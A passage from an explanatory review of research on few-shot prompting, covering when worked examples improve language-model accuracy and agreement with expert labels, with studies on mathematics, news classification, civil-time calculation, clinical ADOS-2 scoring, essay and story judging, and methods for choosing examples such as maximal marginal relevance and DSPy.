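With eight exemplars and the corrected scoring, accuracy did improve significantly for three weaker models: Llama-3.2-1B and two older models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B. It did not improve for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much smaller than either of the older two. Size therefore can't fully explain the difference, and differences in training are the likely reason. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more in the prompt are redundant. The comparison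 between models is the best evidence for this explanation, because the exemplars and the instruction stayed the same while the benefit varied by model.

### Did the models ignore the exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues go further and say that strong models tend to ignore exemplars in mathematics. In separate tests, they replaced half the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced all of them. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model. When Huang and colleagues deleted, repeated or reordered reasoning steps, or slightly altered the numbers, Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary step-by-step prompting lost little accuracy on mathematics, commonsense and logic questions.

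The other argument is that Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads gave the exemplars little weight while the model was writing its answer. But this evidence comes mainly from a single head on one problem and from averages over all the heads in a layer. The work on function vectors found that a small number of heads can do most of in-context learning. An average could easily hide their attention to the exemplars.

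The paper's own error counts also make "ignore" seem too strong. Llama-3.1-8B was almost equally accurate on GSM8K with no exemplars and with eight. It got 91 problems wrong under both prompts, 92 only without exemplars, and 91 only with them. So adding the exemplars flipped 183 answers between right and wrong, about one problem in seven. The model may not have learned anything from them, though, since adding irrelevant text to a prompt can also change its answers.

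The study covers only mathematics, and newer models now outperform all the ones it tested. Its result probably applies most reliably to similar tasks, where the method is standard, the training text contains many solved cases, and the instruction already specifies the answer format.

### One example for a small model, and a loss for larger ones

A faulty script also turned up in a classification task. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. The scores below are macro F1, which is the F1 for each category averaged with equal weight:

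| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

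Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from one example when sorting news articles into four categories. A single labelled article can't show where the boundaries between the categories lie, and the model could already recognise sports news, so the example most likely showed it what form the answer should take.

The losses for the two larger Llama models are harder to believe. Dwivedi and Soni noticed that their first script failed on some of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, which had greatly lowered its measured scores, and they wrote a better one. The row for that model shows the corrected scores, and the drop is still large. However, the code they print for the new script accepts "Science/Technology" but would still reject "Sci/Tech", the original dataset's name for the category. If a model always answered "Sci/Tech" for that category, its F1 there would be zero, and an overall score of 0.907 would fall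 to about 0.68, close to several of the low scores in the table. This may not be what happened, but someone should read the rejected answers before concluding that examples confuse large models.

### Calculating with clocks and calendars

Training is more likely to leave out calculations with civil time, the time on clocks and calendars. When the clocks go forward at 2:00 a.m., one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. Some time zones differ from their neighbours by 45 minutes, and crossing the date line changes the day. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces a benchmark of such problems. GPT-5 Pro wrote the 500 questions in its more natural set, and three people checked them. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

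The researchers compared a minimal instruction with a fuller one, which listed the permitted answer formats and restated the conventions of civil time. They then added two, four or eight exemplars to the fuller instruction. The exemplars were of the same type as the question and gave only the answer, without working. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Minimal instruction | Fuller instruction | 2 exemplars | 4 exemplars | 8 exemplars |
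|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| Phi-4-14B | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

Comparing eight exemplars with the minimal instruction overstates the exemplars' effect. The fuller instruction accounts for 18.2 of Gemma's 29.4-point gain and 17.0 of Phi-4's 18.4-point gain. But Qwen gained only 3.0 points from the instruction and another 38.6 from the exemplars. Mistral also gained mostly from exemplars, and nearly all of that gain came from the first two. Its results with four and eight exemplars differed by one question.

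The benchmark also records how many answers were in a permitted form, whether or not they were correct. Gemma reached 100% on that measure with the fuller instruction alone, so the 11.2 points that the exemplars added can't come from fixing malformed answers. Some of the gain could still come from Gemma choosing the right form for the question, such as a date instead of a time, because the measure accepts any permitted form.

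Better formatting explains part of Qwen's gain. Qwen answered in a permitted form on 64.2% of questions with the fuller instruction and 96.2% with two exemplars, while its score rose from 13.2% to 41.0%. But only about 21% of its well-formed answers under the fuller instruction were right. If its malformed answers had been right equally often, perfect formatting would have raised its score only to about 21%. This estimate is rough, since the questions with malformed answers may have been harder or easier than the rest, but it suggests that most of the gain came from something other than format.

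The benchmark also has conventions that a model would be very unlikely to follow unless they were in the prompt. In the synthetic questions that the exemplars came from, a count of working days starts with the next weekday as day one, and the answer always falls at 09:00. A couple of solved cases would show both conventions. It is unclear whether such conventions explain Qwen's gain, because the scores with exemplars aren't broken down by question type.

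GPT-5-nano's and Gemini's scores fell as the number of exemplars grew because more answers were missing, and missing answers were scored as wrong. The runs with two, four and eight exemplars returned 478, 456 and 412 answers out of 500. Of the answers returned, GPT-5-nano got about 80%, 81% and 82% right, and Gemini about 74%, 73% and 77%. The gains weren't confined to the weakest models. With two exemplars, even with missing answers scored as wrong, Gemini scored 8.2 points higher than it did under the fuller instruction, and GPT-5-nano scored 3.6 points higher.

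Some models also scored higher with exemplars than after fine-tuning. The researchers trained several models on 60,011 synthetic problems and tested them on the 500 natural questions. Phi-4 scored 36.6% after this training, compared with 46.4% from eight exemplars and no training. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.6% after training and 42.2% with exemplars. Mistral did better with training than with exemplars, scoring 45.2%. The trained models did much better on synthetic problems, so they may have learned the templates too closely.

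### When something is missing and examples don't supply it

The explanation fits the results fairly well so far, but it needs correcting to account for the civil-time results. The fuller instruction specified the allowed answer formats, yet Qwen still used other formats on more than a third of the questions. Two examples almost eliminated these errors. So examples can also help when the instruction contains the information but the model fails to apply it.

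Examples also seem to help with unusual procedures. Huang and colleagues tested Skeleton-of-Thought, in which the model outlines its answer and then fills in each part. Without examples, this method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH subset from 75.0% to 46.2%. With more examples, it came close to ordinary step-by-step reasoning on both sets of mathematics problems, and with four or more it outperformed ordinary reasoning on commonsense questions. The model was familiar with ordinary reasoning but presumably not with writing an outline first. However, two other methods, which make the model reason in very short notes, improved little with more examples on GSM8K, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't guarantee that examples will help.

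One example can be enough to show a model that its answer goes at the end, but a few examples sometimes contain too little information to teach it a difficult judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a model predicts which of two research ideas will do better in experiments. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did poorly on this test. Adding three examples changed its accuracy from 57.65% to 57.89% at its lowest reasoning setting, from 59.61% to 59.03% at the medium setting, and from 61.10% to 60.41% at the highest. Much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5 after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pairs. The labelled pairs therefore contained useful information that GPT-5 lacked, but three of them weren't enough to convey it.

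This explanation risks being circular, because any gain from examples can be taken as a sign that something was missing, and no gain as a sign that nothing was. A fair test requires naming what is missing in advance, writing it into the instruction, and checking whether the gain from examples disappears. The civil-time comparison comes closest to such a test, and its result depends on the model. The gain nearly disappeared for Phi-4, shrank for Gemma, and stayed large for Qwen. Anyone deciding whether examples are worth adding for a new task can run the same comparison, and should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before trusting the scores.

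None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026. The mathematics results suggest that better-trained models will need fewer examples for standard tasks, but a model can't learn a convention in training if it exists only in one organisation's files.

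## Do expert-labelled examples bring a model closer to the experts?

In tasks such as essay marking and clinical coding, the standard is what experts would decide, so an obvious way to convey it to a model is to show it cases that experts have already decided. To test whether this works, researchers have to measure the model's agreement with the experts, and closer agreement is easy to confuse with other kinds of improvement.

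### Consistency and agreement

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) helped make language models popular as judges with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which included a test of a few-shot judge. They had models and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of chatbot answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. They defined agreement between two kinds of judge as the probability that randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

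A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the two answers. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but it agrees with people only as often as they prefer the longer answer. Examples could easily make a judge more consistent by giving it a simple rule like this, without bringing it any closer to the people it stands in for. Consistency still has some value, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random can't agree closely with anyone.

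Even a high rate of agreement can overstate how well a model matches human judgement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. On average, kappa was 38.6 points below the raw match rate on MT-Bench and 10.4 points below it on RewardBench.

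### Three scored children in the prompt

In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert-labelled examples help models score the ADOS-2, a standard assessment for autism. A trained examiner leads a child through activities such as conversation, storytelling and make-believe play, then scores the child's behaviour on a list of items. The researchers used recordings of 48 children, assessed in Chinese in sessions of 28 to 84 minutes, and picked the eight items that can be judged from speech, including conversation, rapport and stereotyped language. Each item gets a 0, 1 or 2, with higher scores for greater difficulties. The study tested whether a model could reproduce the clinicians' item scores, not whether it could diagnose autism.

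Lin and colleagues set aside eight children only to check the output format, which left 40 for the test. They registered their hypotheses, measures and pass criteria before any scoring, so they couldn't pick out a flattering comparison afterwards. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran on their own servers.

In the few-shot condition, the model first read the relevant parts of a child's transcript and listed up to eight pieces of evidence, with quotations but no scores. It then received the rubric for the item and similar evidence about three other children, called anchors. Clinicians had scored the three anchors 0, 1 and 2, and the prompt included these scores. Finally, the model scored the first child.

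As a corrupted-label control, the researchers then ran the same prompts with every anchor's score changed, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 0. This made all the labels wrong, but the prompt still had one example of each score, in the same format and at the same length. If correct labels do better than wrong ones, the advantage must come from the clinicians' judgement. A comparison with a zero-shot prompt can't show that, since wrongly labelled examples can help too.

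The table gives the results for the 40 children. The kappas use quadratic weighting and are averages over the eight items.

| What the model received | Mean kappa | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, no examples | 0.30 | 45% |
| Evidence list, no examples | 0.22 | 37% |
| Evidence list, three anchors with correct scores | 0.25 | 38% |
| Evidence list, three anchors with wrong scores | 0.23 | 40% |

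All four kappas are low. Giving each child the most common score among the other children would have produced exact matches 42% of the time, more often than the few-shot prompt did.

The prompt with no examples gave the best result, but it also contained the whole transcript, while the few-shot prompt contained only a short list of evidence, so the result doesn't show that examples did harm. In a comparison they had not preregistered, Lin and colleagues found that the whole transcript beat the evidence list when neither came with examples. The entire advantage came from the five items that concern the session as a whole, such as rapport. A fair test of the examples compares prompts that all use the evidence list. In those comparisons, adding correctly scored examples raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.25, and corrupting their scores lowered it to 0.23.

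### Labels that changed the scores without improving them

The labels affected the model's scores. Replacing correct labels with wrong ones changed 107 of 318 scores (34%). With three possible scores, a changed score can move to either of two others, so about half the changes would match the direction of the wrong labels by chance. The actual share was 61%, which is more than chance would readily explain.

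But the changes nearly cancelled out. When the researchers replaced the clinicians' labels with wrong ones, 45 scores went from wrong to right, 38 went from right to wrong, and 24 went from one wrong score to another. The wrong labels therefore produced seven more exact matches than the real ones.

Without a separate test of whether the examples helped, someone who saw a third of the scores move, mostly in the direction of the labels, might reasonably conclude that the model had learned the clinicians' scale.

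Some of the 34% may be noise, since Lin and colleagues did not measure how much the scores vary between runs of the same prompt. They also ran a version without reasoning, which avoids this problem because the model's answer is the most probable score. In that version, wrong labels changed 14% of the scores, and 67% of the changes followed the wrong labels. Kappa was 0.23 with correct labels and 0.24 with wrong ones. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had a kappa of 0.26 with both sets. Wrong labels changed only 10% of its scores, and the changes did not tend to follow the wrong labels.

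Random labels did little damage in the tests by Min and colleagues, probably because the models had already learned the rule. That doesn't explain the result here, because this model agreed poorly with the clinicians and so had plenty to learn from correct labels.

Another part of the study may explain why it didn't. In one condition, the model only judges whether the new child shows fewer, similar or more difficulties than each anchor, without seeing the anchors' scores, and a fixed formula converts these judgements into a score. For each possible score, the formula multiplies 0.7 for every judgement that fits the score and 0.15 for every judgement that doesn't, then picks the score with the largest product. Suppose the model judges that the new child shows more difficulties than the child scored 0, about as many as the child scored 1, and fewer than the child scored 2. All three judgements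 fit a score of 1, so its product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. Only the first judgement fits a score of 2, so the product for that score is 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.016.

The model was meant to supply the comparisons, and the clinicians the scale. This method reached a kappa of 0.22, not significantly different from the 0.15 it reached with wrong labels. The model's comparisons were right only 46% of the time, about as often as comparisons derived from the scores it had given each child separately (45%). If a model can't reliably tell whether a new child has more difficulties than an anchor, knowing the anchor's true score doesn't help it much. The same thing may have happened in the few-shot condition, but nobody has tested this.

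The model could apply the rubric when the evidence was clear. With the prompt for whole transcripts, it reached a kappa of 0.90 on short, unambiguous descriptions written by the researchers. On real transcripts, it gave most children the middle score. For the quality of the child's social responses, 37 of the 40 got a 1. The probabilities behind these answers contained more information than the answers did. When the model's scores were averaged using those probabilities as weights, the averages correctly ordered 91% of the pairs of children whose clinician scores were two levels apart.

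Lin and colleagues exploited this without any examples in the prompt. They applied batch calibration, which adjusts each child's probabilities using the outputs for the whole group, and kappa for whole transcripts rose from 0.30 to 0.46. When they instead set the cut-points between 0, 1 and 2 for each child using the clinician scores of the other 47, kappa reached 0.50. So a large part of the disagreement came from how the model used the scale, which scored examples might have corrected. However, they ran these analyses after the main results and on the same children, and the cut-points did not significantly improve DeepSeek's scores. They also tried a cruder method, replacing each score from the evidence lists with the most common clinician score among children who had received that score, and this reduced kappa from 0.22 to 0.06.

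### What forty children can't rule out

The advantage of correct labels over wrong ones wasn't significant, but it may still be real. It was 0.01, calculated from the unrounded kappas, with a lower 95% bound of −0.08. If the uncertainty is about as large in the other direction, a true advantage of around 0.1 would also fit the data, which would be a worthwhile gain for a judge that starts at a kappa of 0.22. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study can't show whether there is a small one or none.

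The design also used only one anchor per score, chosen by a fixed rule that ignored how similar the anchor was to the new child. More anchors, or better chosen ones, might have brought the model's scores closer to the clinicians'. The automatic transcripts didn't mark who was speaking, so the model had to infer which words were the child's. Each child had only one set of clinician scores, so the model's kappa can't be compared with one between clinicians.

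Correct labels can help in other conditions. Mishra and colleagues showed this by swapping the labels on example reports of political violence, which were chosen for their similarity to the new report. A model can probably use the label on a very similar case directly, but when the example is an unrelated child, it has to work out how the two children compare.

### Mathematics tasks and a moving baseline

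*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two AI tools judge the amount of thinking a mathematics task demands of students, which teachers often find hard to judge. The tools were Google's Gemini and Coteach, a tool for teachers built on Anthropic's Claude. A published guide defines four levels of demand, from recalling a fact to solving a problem with no standard method, and experts trained in the guide had classified 12 test tasks. Each tool was given the guide alone, and then the guide with eight other expert-classified tasks, two per level.

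With the examples, Gemini went from 7 correct answers out of 12 to 8, and Coteach from 6 to 9. Fox and colleagues describe these as substantial improvements, and conclude that work on the prompt is more reliable than waiting for better models. Twelve tasks are weak evidence for these claims. Across both tools, the examples corrected five answers and made one correct answer wrong. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur more than a fifth of the time.

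The results without examples also changed over time. Seven weeks earlier, Coteach had classified 9 tasks correctly with the guide alone, as many as it later did with the examples. Gemini got 7 right on both dates, but after Google replaced the underlying model, three of its answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. With changes this large, a single run of each prompt isn't enough to separate the effect of the examples from ordinary variation. The few-shot condition also used a different file format for the guide, and no condition tested examples with wrong labels.

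When given examples, Gemini classified none of the three most demanding tasks correctly, and the other tool classified at most two. These tasks count as demanding because they have no standard method, which may be hard to convey with two examples. Fox and colleagues suspect that the tools rely on surface features of the wording, and suggest explicitly telling the tools to consider what a task does not require.

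### Highlighting the relevant passage

Search engines need people to decide which documents are relevant to a query, and researchers increasingly use language models for that work. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) also examined whether a model picks a document for the right reason. It used a collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted all the text relevant to a query, and nothing else. The prompt contained six examples, each with a query, an article and the highlighted passages. The model then had to extract the relevant passages from a new article.

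The researchers used examples in every highlighting prompt, so there is no zero-shot result to compare against, but they did compare different sets of examples. On the 4,858 relevant articles from 2009, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.72 with examples from very short articles. With examples from longer articles, precision fell to 0.58 and recall rose to 0.81. The choice of examples changed how much text the model highlighted, but its overall match with the assessors stayed almost the same, with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.67.

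A further test looked more promising. Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the cases on which two models had done very badly. Average precision rose from 0.25, the best result with the earlier sets of examples, to 0.34 when they used examples in which only a small part of each article was relevant. It was 0.16 with examples in which a large part was relevant, so the content of human-made examples clearly mattered here. But the researchers report only precision for these cases, and a model can raise its precision by highlighting less, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4o-mini found more of what the assessors had marked.

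### A story judge that failed on new stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a few-shot judge to rate short stories for qualities such as authenticity, empathy and narrative complexity. The researchers started with 97 stories that readers had already rated. They took five, seven or ten examples from a fifth of these stories and used the rest to test the judge, which passed.

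The best single judge, Llama 3.1 70B with seven examples, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the readers' average ratings. An earlier zero-shot judge had reached about 0.51, but it used GPT-4o, so the difference could come from the model, the examples or both. A combination of the best judge for each quality reached 0.64. The researchers call this figure optimistic because they chose and tested the combination on the same stories.

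Correlations can also be high while absolute agreement is low, as *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of research on automated marking, points out. A judge that gives every story exactly one point more than the readers do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score.

The researchers used the combined judge on 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story from a model trained for reasoning and one from a model without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read the same pairs. They preferred the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of their votes, while the judge preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs. For the pairs from the company DeepSeek, the readers slightly preferred the stories from the model without reasoning training, but the judge still chose the reasoning model 19 times out of 20.

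The readers agreed with each other at a rate close to chance, so no judge could have matched all of them. But a judge as unsure as they were would have split its preferences, and this one almost never did. It tended to score stories with shorter sentences higher, which may explain part of its preference. The original 97 stories included many by weaker models and differed more in quality. Neither the examples from that collection nor the judge's good correlation on it showed how the judge would behave when both stories were competent.

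### A clear gain in essay scoring

The largest improvement in agreement comes from *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), which compares a single model grading essays with a group of model "agents" grading them together. The study tests both setups with no examples and with 12 examples, two for each score level, and compares their scores with those people had given the same essays.

| Grader | Weighted kappa, no examples | Weighted kappa, 12 examples | Exact matches, no examples | Exact matches, 12 examples |
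|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.57 | 0.72 | 49.1% | 54.0% |
| Several agents | 0.59 | 0.75 | 47.6% | 57.1% |

The examples raised agreement far more than the extra agents did. For the single model, they raised weighted kappa by 0.15 but exact matches by only 5 percentage points. This suggests the examples helped mainly by reducing large errors, which weighted kappa penalizes most.

According to the study, the examples helped the graders calibrate their assessments. That may be right, but the study tested only these four conditions, so it had no corrupted-label control. Twelve examples with two essays at every level also show a model that the top and bottom scores are in regular use. A grader that had been bunching its scores in the middle might spread them out after seeing that, even with the scores shuffled among the essays. The ADOS-2 study also had examples at every level, and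 they didn't have this effect, but its transcripts were much harder to judge than essays.

If a school only wants marks closer to its teachers', the cause of the gain doesn't matter. The missing control matters more when the school has to decide how much to spend on the examples. Paying senior examiners to mark them carefully is worthwhile unless shuffled scores work nearly as well.

Other research on essay scoring is less encouraging. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found no clear systematic difference between zero-shot prompts and prompts that combined examples with step-by-step reasoning, although it notes that earlier studies reported improvements. Conventional machine-learning systems agreed more closely with the human markers than the language models did. The paper also warns that a grader that closely matches biased marks will reproduce the bias.

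### Reference examples that no expert scored

Some prompts contain scored examples that look like expert judgements but aren't. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) tested whether a reference example improves GPT-5.4 as a judge. Each of the benchmark's 1,753 items has a query and four responses, one of which is correct. The model scored every response from 1 to 10, and it got an item right only if it scored the correct response higher than each of the other three.

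The reference example consisted of another query, a response to it and a score out of ten. GPT-5.4 had produced that score itself. The benchmark's labels determined whether the response was a good or a bad one, but the number attached to it carried no expert judgement. Lail tried several kinds of example, both with a single call to the model and with the average score from eight calls. The table shows the percentage of items that it got right:

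| Reference example | One call | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| Good response | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Bad response | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| One good and one bad | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Response from a different category | 72.4 | 81.7 |

With one call, the examples added between 0.7 and 2.1 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. An example from a different category, such as a safety question before a mathematics question, did as well as a good response from the same category. So the small gain, if it is real, didn't come from the model learning what counts as a good answer in that category. The gain disappeared with eight calls.

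Averaging makes a judge's scores less noisy, and here that also made them more accurate. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the scoring rule, which treats ties as errors, and averaging reduced ties from 353 to 77. The example may have given the model a slightly steadier scale, which no longer helped once averaging had removed most of the noise.

A written criterion did better than any of the examples. For each category, Lail added one sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. This raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and by 2.1 points with eight. With eight calls, accuracy was 83.6% with the criterion alone and 82.6% when the prompt also included a bad reference example. The experiment does not show whether scores from human experts would have helped more than the model's own.

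## Which examples should be shown, how many, and in what order?

A forum with a pool of 1,000 decided comments can choose five in about 8 trillion ways, and can put each set in 120 orders. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have proposed procedures for choosing. Most date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers were using GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Later tests on human-labelled tasks don't always favour the more elaborate procedures.

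### Fixed sets, random draws and nearest neighbours

In the simplest procedure, an expert reads through the pool and picks a handful of cases to include in every prompt. The gardening moderator might pick one comment for each thing the members argue about, such as sarcasm or swearing. When a decision looks odd, the moderator can reread all the cases in a minute. But experts can't easily tell which cases will change the model's answers, and they may pick textbook cases that it would have got right anyway.

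Software can draw cases at random from the pool, either once for all prompts or again for each item. Random selection is mainly useful as a baseline, since a method that can't beat it isn't worth the effort. Scores vary from one draw to the next, so a single draw is a poor baseline. A common variant is to draw the same number of cases from each category, so that every category is represented.

Retrieval picks different examples for each item. The standard version, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues (2022) described in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, picks the cases whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the new item's. GPT-3 answered 28.6% of the general-knowledge questions in Natural Questions correctly with random examples and 41.6% with retrieved ones.

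The cases closest in meaning to an input aren't always the most helpful examples, so Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2022), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever to find helpful ones. For a case with a known answer, they shortlisted other cases from the pool, placed each one separately before it, and recorded the probability that a language model gave to the known answer. If "remove" is the right answer and gets a probability of 0.8 after one example and 0.3 after another, the retriever learns to favour the first for similar inputs. After many comparisons, its embeddings place each input near the examples that helped. The trained retriever beat ordinary retrieval on tasks that translate requests into a formal language. However, it needs a pool large enough to train on, and it scores each example separately, so it can pick several that are nearly identical.

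### Choosing examples as a set

Near-duplicates are a problem for ordinary retrieval too. If the five most similar comments all say that July pruning is stupid, the last four add very little. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results, builds the set one example at a time and subtracts a penalty for repetition:

score = λ × similarity to the new item − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any example already chosen

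The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the pool contains three cases, and λ is 0.5, so that both parts count equally. Case A has a similarity of 0.90 to the new item, B has 0.85 and C has 0.60. With nothing chosen yet, A wins. B is 0.95 similar to A, while C is only 0.20 similar to it, so the scores for second place are

B: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.05

C: 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20

The method chooses C, although B is much closer to the new item. With λ above 0.75, it would choose B. The formula doesn't determine the right λ for a given task, so someone has to try several values on labelled cases.

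A determinantal point process scores a whole set at once. It arranges the similarities between examples in a grid, scales them by each example's relevance to the new item, and calculates the grid's determinant, a number that shrinks towards zero as the examples become copies of each other. For two examples, the determinant is

relevance₁² × relevance₂² × (1 − similarity²)

With the same figures, A and B together score 0.81 × 0.7225 × 0.0975, or 0.057. A and C score 0.81 × 0.36 × 0.96, or 0.280, so the process would be about five times as likely to choose A and C. Ye and colleagues (2023) applied this process to prompts in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, using feedback from a language model to train the part that measures relevance.

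Vote-k, from *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Su and colleagues, 2022), chooses which unlabelled texts people should label. Each text votes for its nearest neighbours, and the text with the most votes is chosen first. Votes from texts that already have a chosen neighbour then lose most of their weight, so the next choice tends to come from a different part of the collection. Once the chosen texts are labelled, ordinary retrieval picks examples from them. Su and colleagues reported a relative gain over labelling random texts of 12.9% with 18 labels and 11.4% with 100.

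### Letting software search

Another approach is to try many sets of examples and keep the best. DSPy, a programming framework that Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this. The user supplies labelled cases and a way of scoring answers. In one common procedure, a model answers some of the cases, and DSPy keeps those the model got right, along with any reasoning it wrote. DSPy then assembles many sets from these, tests each on other labelled cases, and returns the highest-scoring one.

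When software picks the highest-scoring set of examples, that score usually overstates the set's accuracy. Suppose 20 candidate sets all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the software tests each on 50 cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and if the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would average around 82%. Measuring the chosen set's accuracy therefore requires more labelled cases that were not used in the search. Keeping only the cases that the model got right also tends to discard the difficult ones, which are likely to contain the most information about where an expert draws the line. DSPy can partly avoid this by adding labelled cases that the model did not solve.

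Automatic search did little to improve judges in at least one recent test. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried GEPA, which mainly rewrites the instruction rather than choosing examples. Open models passed the test for replacing a human annotator on 18.8% of attempts with GEPA and 19.8% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. A search over examples might have done better, but this result is a reason to check that a search helps before adopting it.

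### When similar examples beat random ones, and when they don't

In *LLMs as Data Annotators*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025) compared random with retrieved examples for entity annotation, which means marking every name or term of a certain kind in a sentence. They used four human-labelled datasets, including CoNLL-2003 (ordinary names of people, organisations and places), WNUT-17 (rare and emerging names in noisy text) and SKILLSPAN (soft skills mentioned in job advertisements).

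They set aside 30% of each training collection as the exemplar pool and had language models label the rest. Then they trained RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, on those labels and tested it on sentences that humans had labelled. The score is therefore indirect: it measures how useful the labels are for training, not how closely they match an annotator's. These are the F1 scores with 25 examples, using a small open embedding model for retrieval:

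| Labels from | CoNLL-2003, random | CoNLL-2003, retrieved | WNUT-17, random | WNUT-17, retrieved | SKILLSPAN, random | SKILLSPAN, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 78.8 | 85.7 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama, 70B | 76.1 | 84.7 | 48.0 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73.0 | 86.6 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.3 | 82.1 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 17.9 | 21.9 |

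For comparison, RoBERTa scored 92.1, 54.9 and 54.8 when it trained on human labels.

Retrieved examples gave better results than random ones in every comparison on ordinary names and soft skills, but worse results in every comparison on rare names (WNUT-17). Using an embedding model from OpenAI changed the figures but not which method did better in any of the twelve cases. Ul Haq and colleagues' own results at 25 examples therefore contradict their conclusions that retrieval consistently outperforms random examples on every dataset and that WNUT-17 benefits most. With 75 examples, retrieval overtook random selection on WNUT-17 for the two smaller models, but not for the two larger ones.

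Random examples did better than examples chosen for each passage in a study of peer reviews. *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise "lazy thinking", meaning criticism that dismisses a paper with an unsupported stock complaint, such as "not novel". Experts had sorted passages from reviews into 16 kinds of lazy thinking, plus one category for passages without any and one for passages too vague to judge. The researchers gave seven open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, one, two or three examples, which were either a fixed random set or chosen for each passage using shared words, embeddings or vote-k.

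The fixed random set did best, especially for the Mistral and Qwen models. A single fixed example raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma by 20 points, to 75.6%, when the task was only to classify passages as lazy or not. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that the models may be learning the format of the task from the examples rather than the task itself. If so, the choice of example would hardly matter.

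The test used only 50 passages, so each passage counts for two percentage points. The experts' kappa with each other on these passages was 0.52, which limits how well any judge could score. The test doesn't show that random examples are better in general. Mishra and colleagues found that similar examples always beat random ones on political texts, where simply taking a vote of the retrieved labels also did well.

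### What might explain the disagreement

One likely reason is that the pool of examples was small. In the peer-review study, the examples came from two earlier rounds of labelling, both of the same 50 passages, so many new passages probably had no close match to retrieve.

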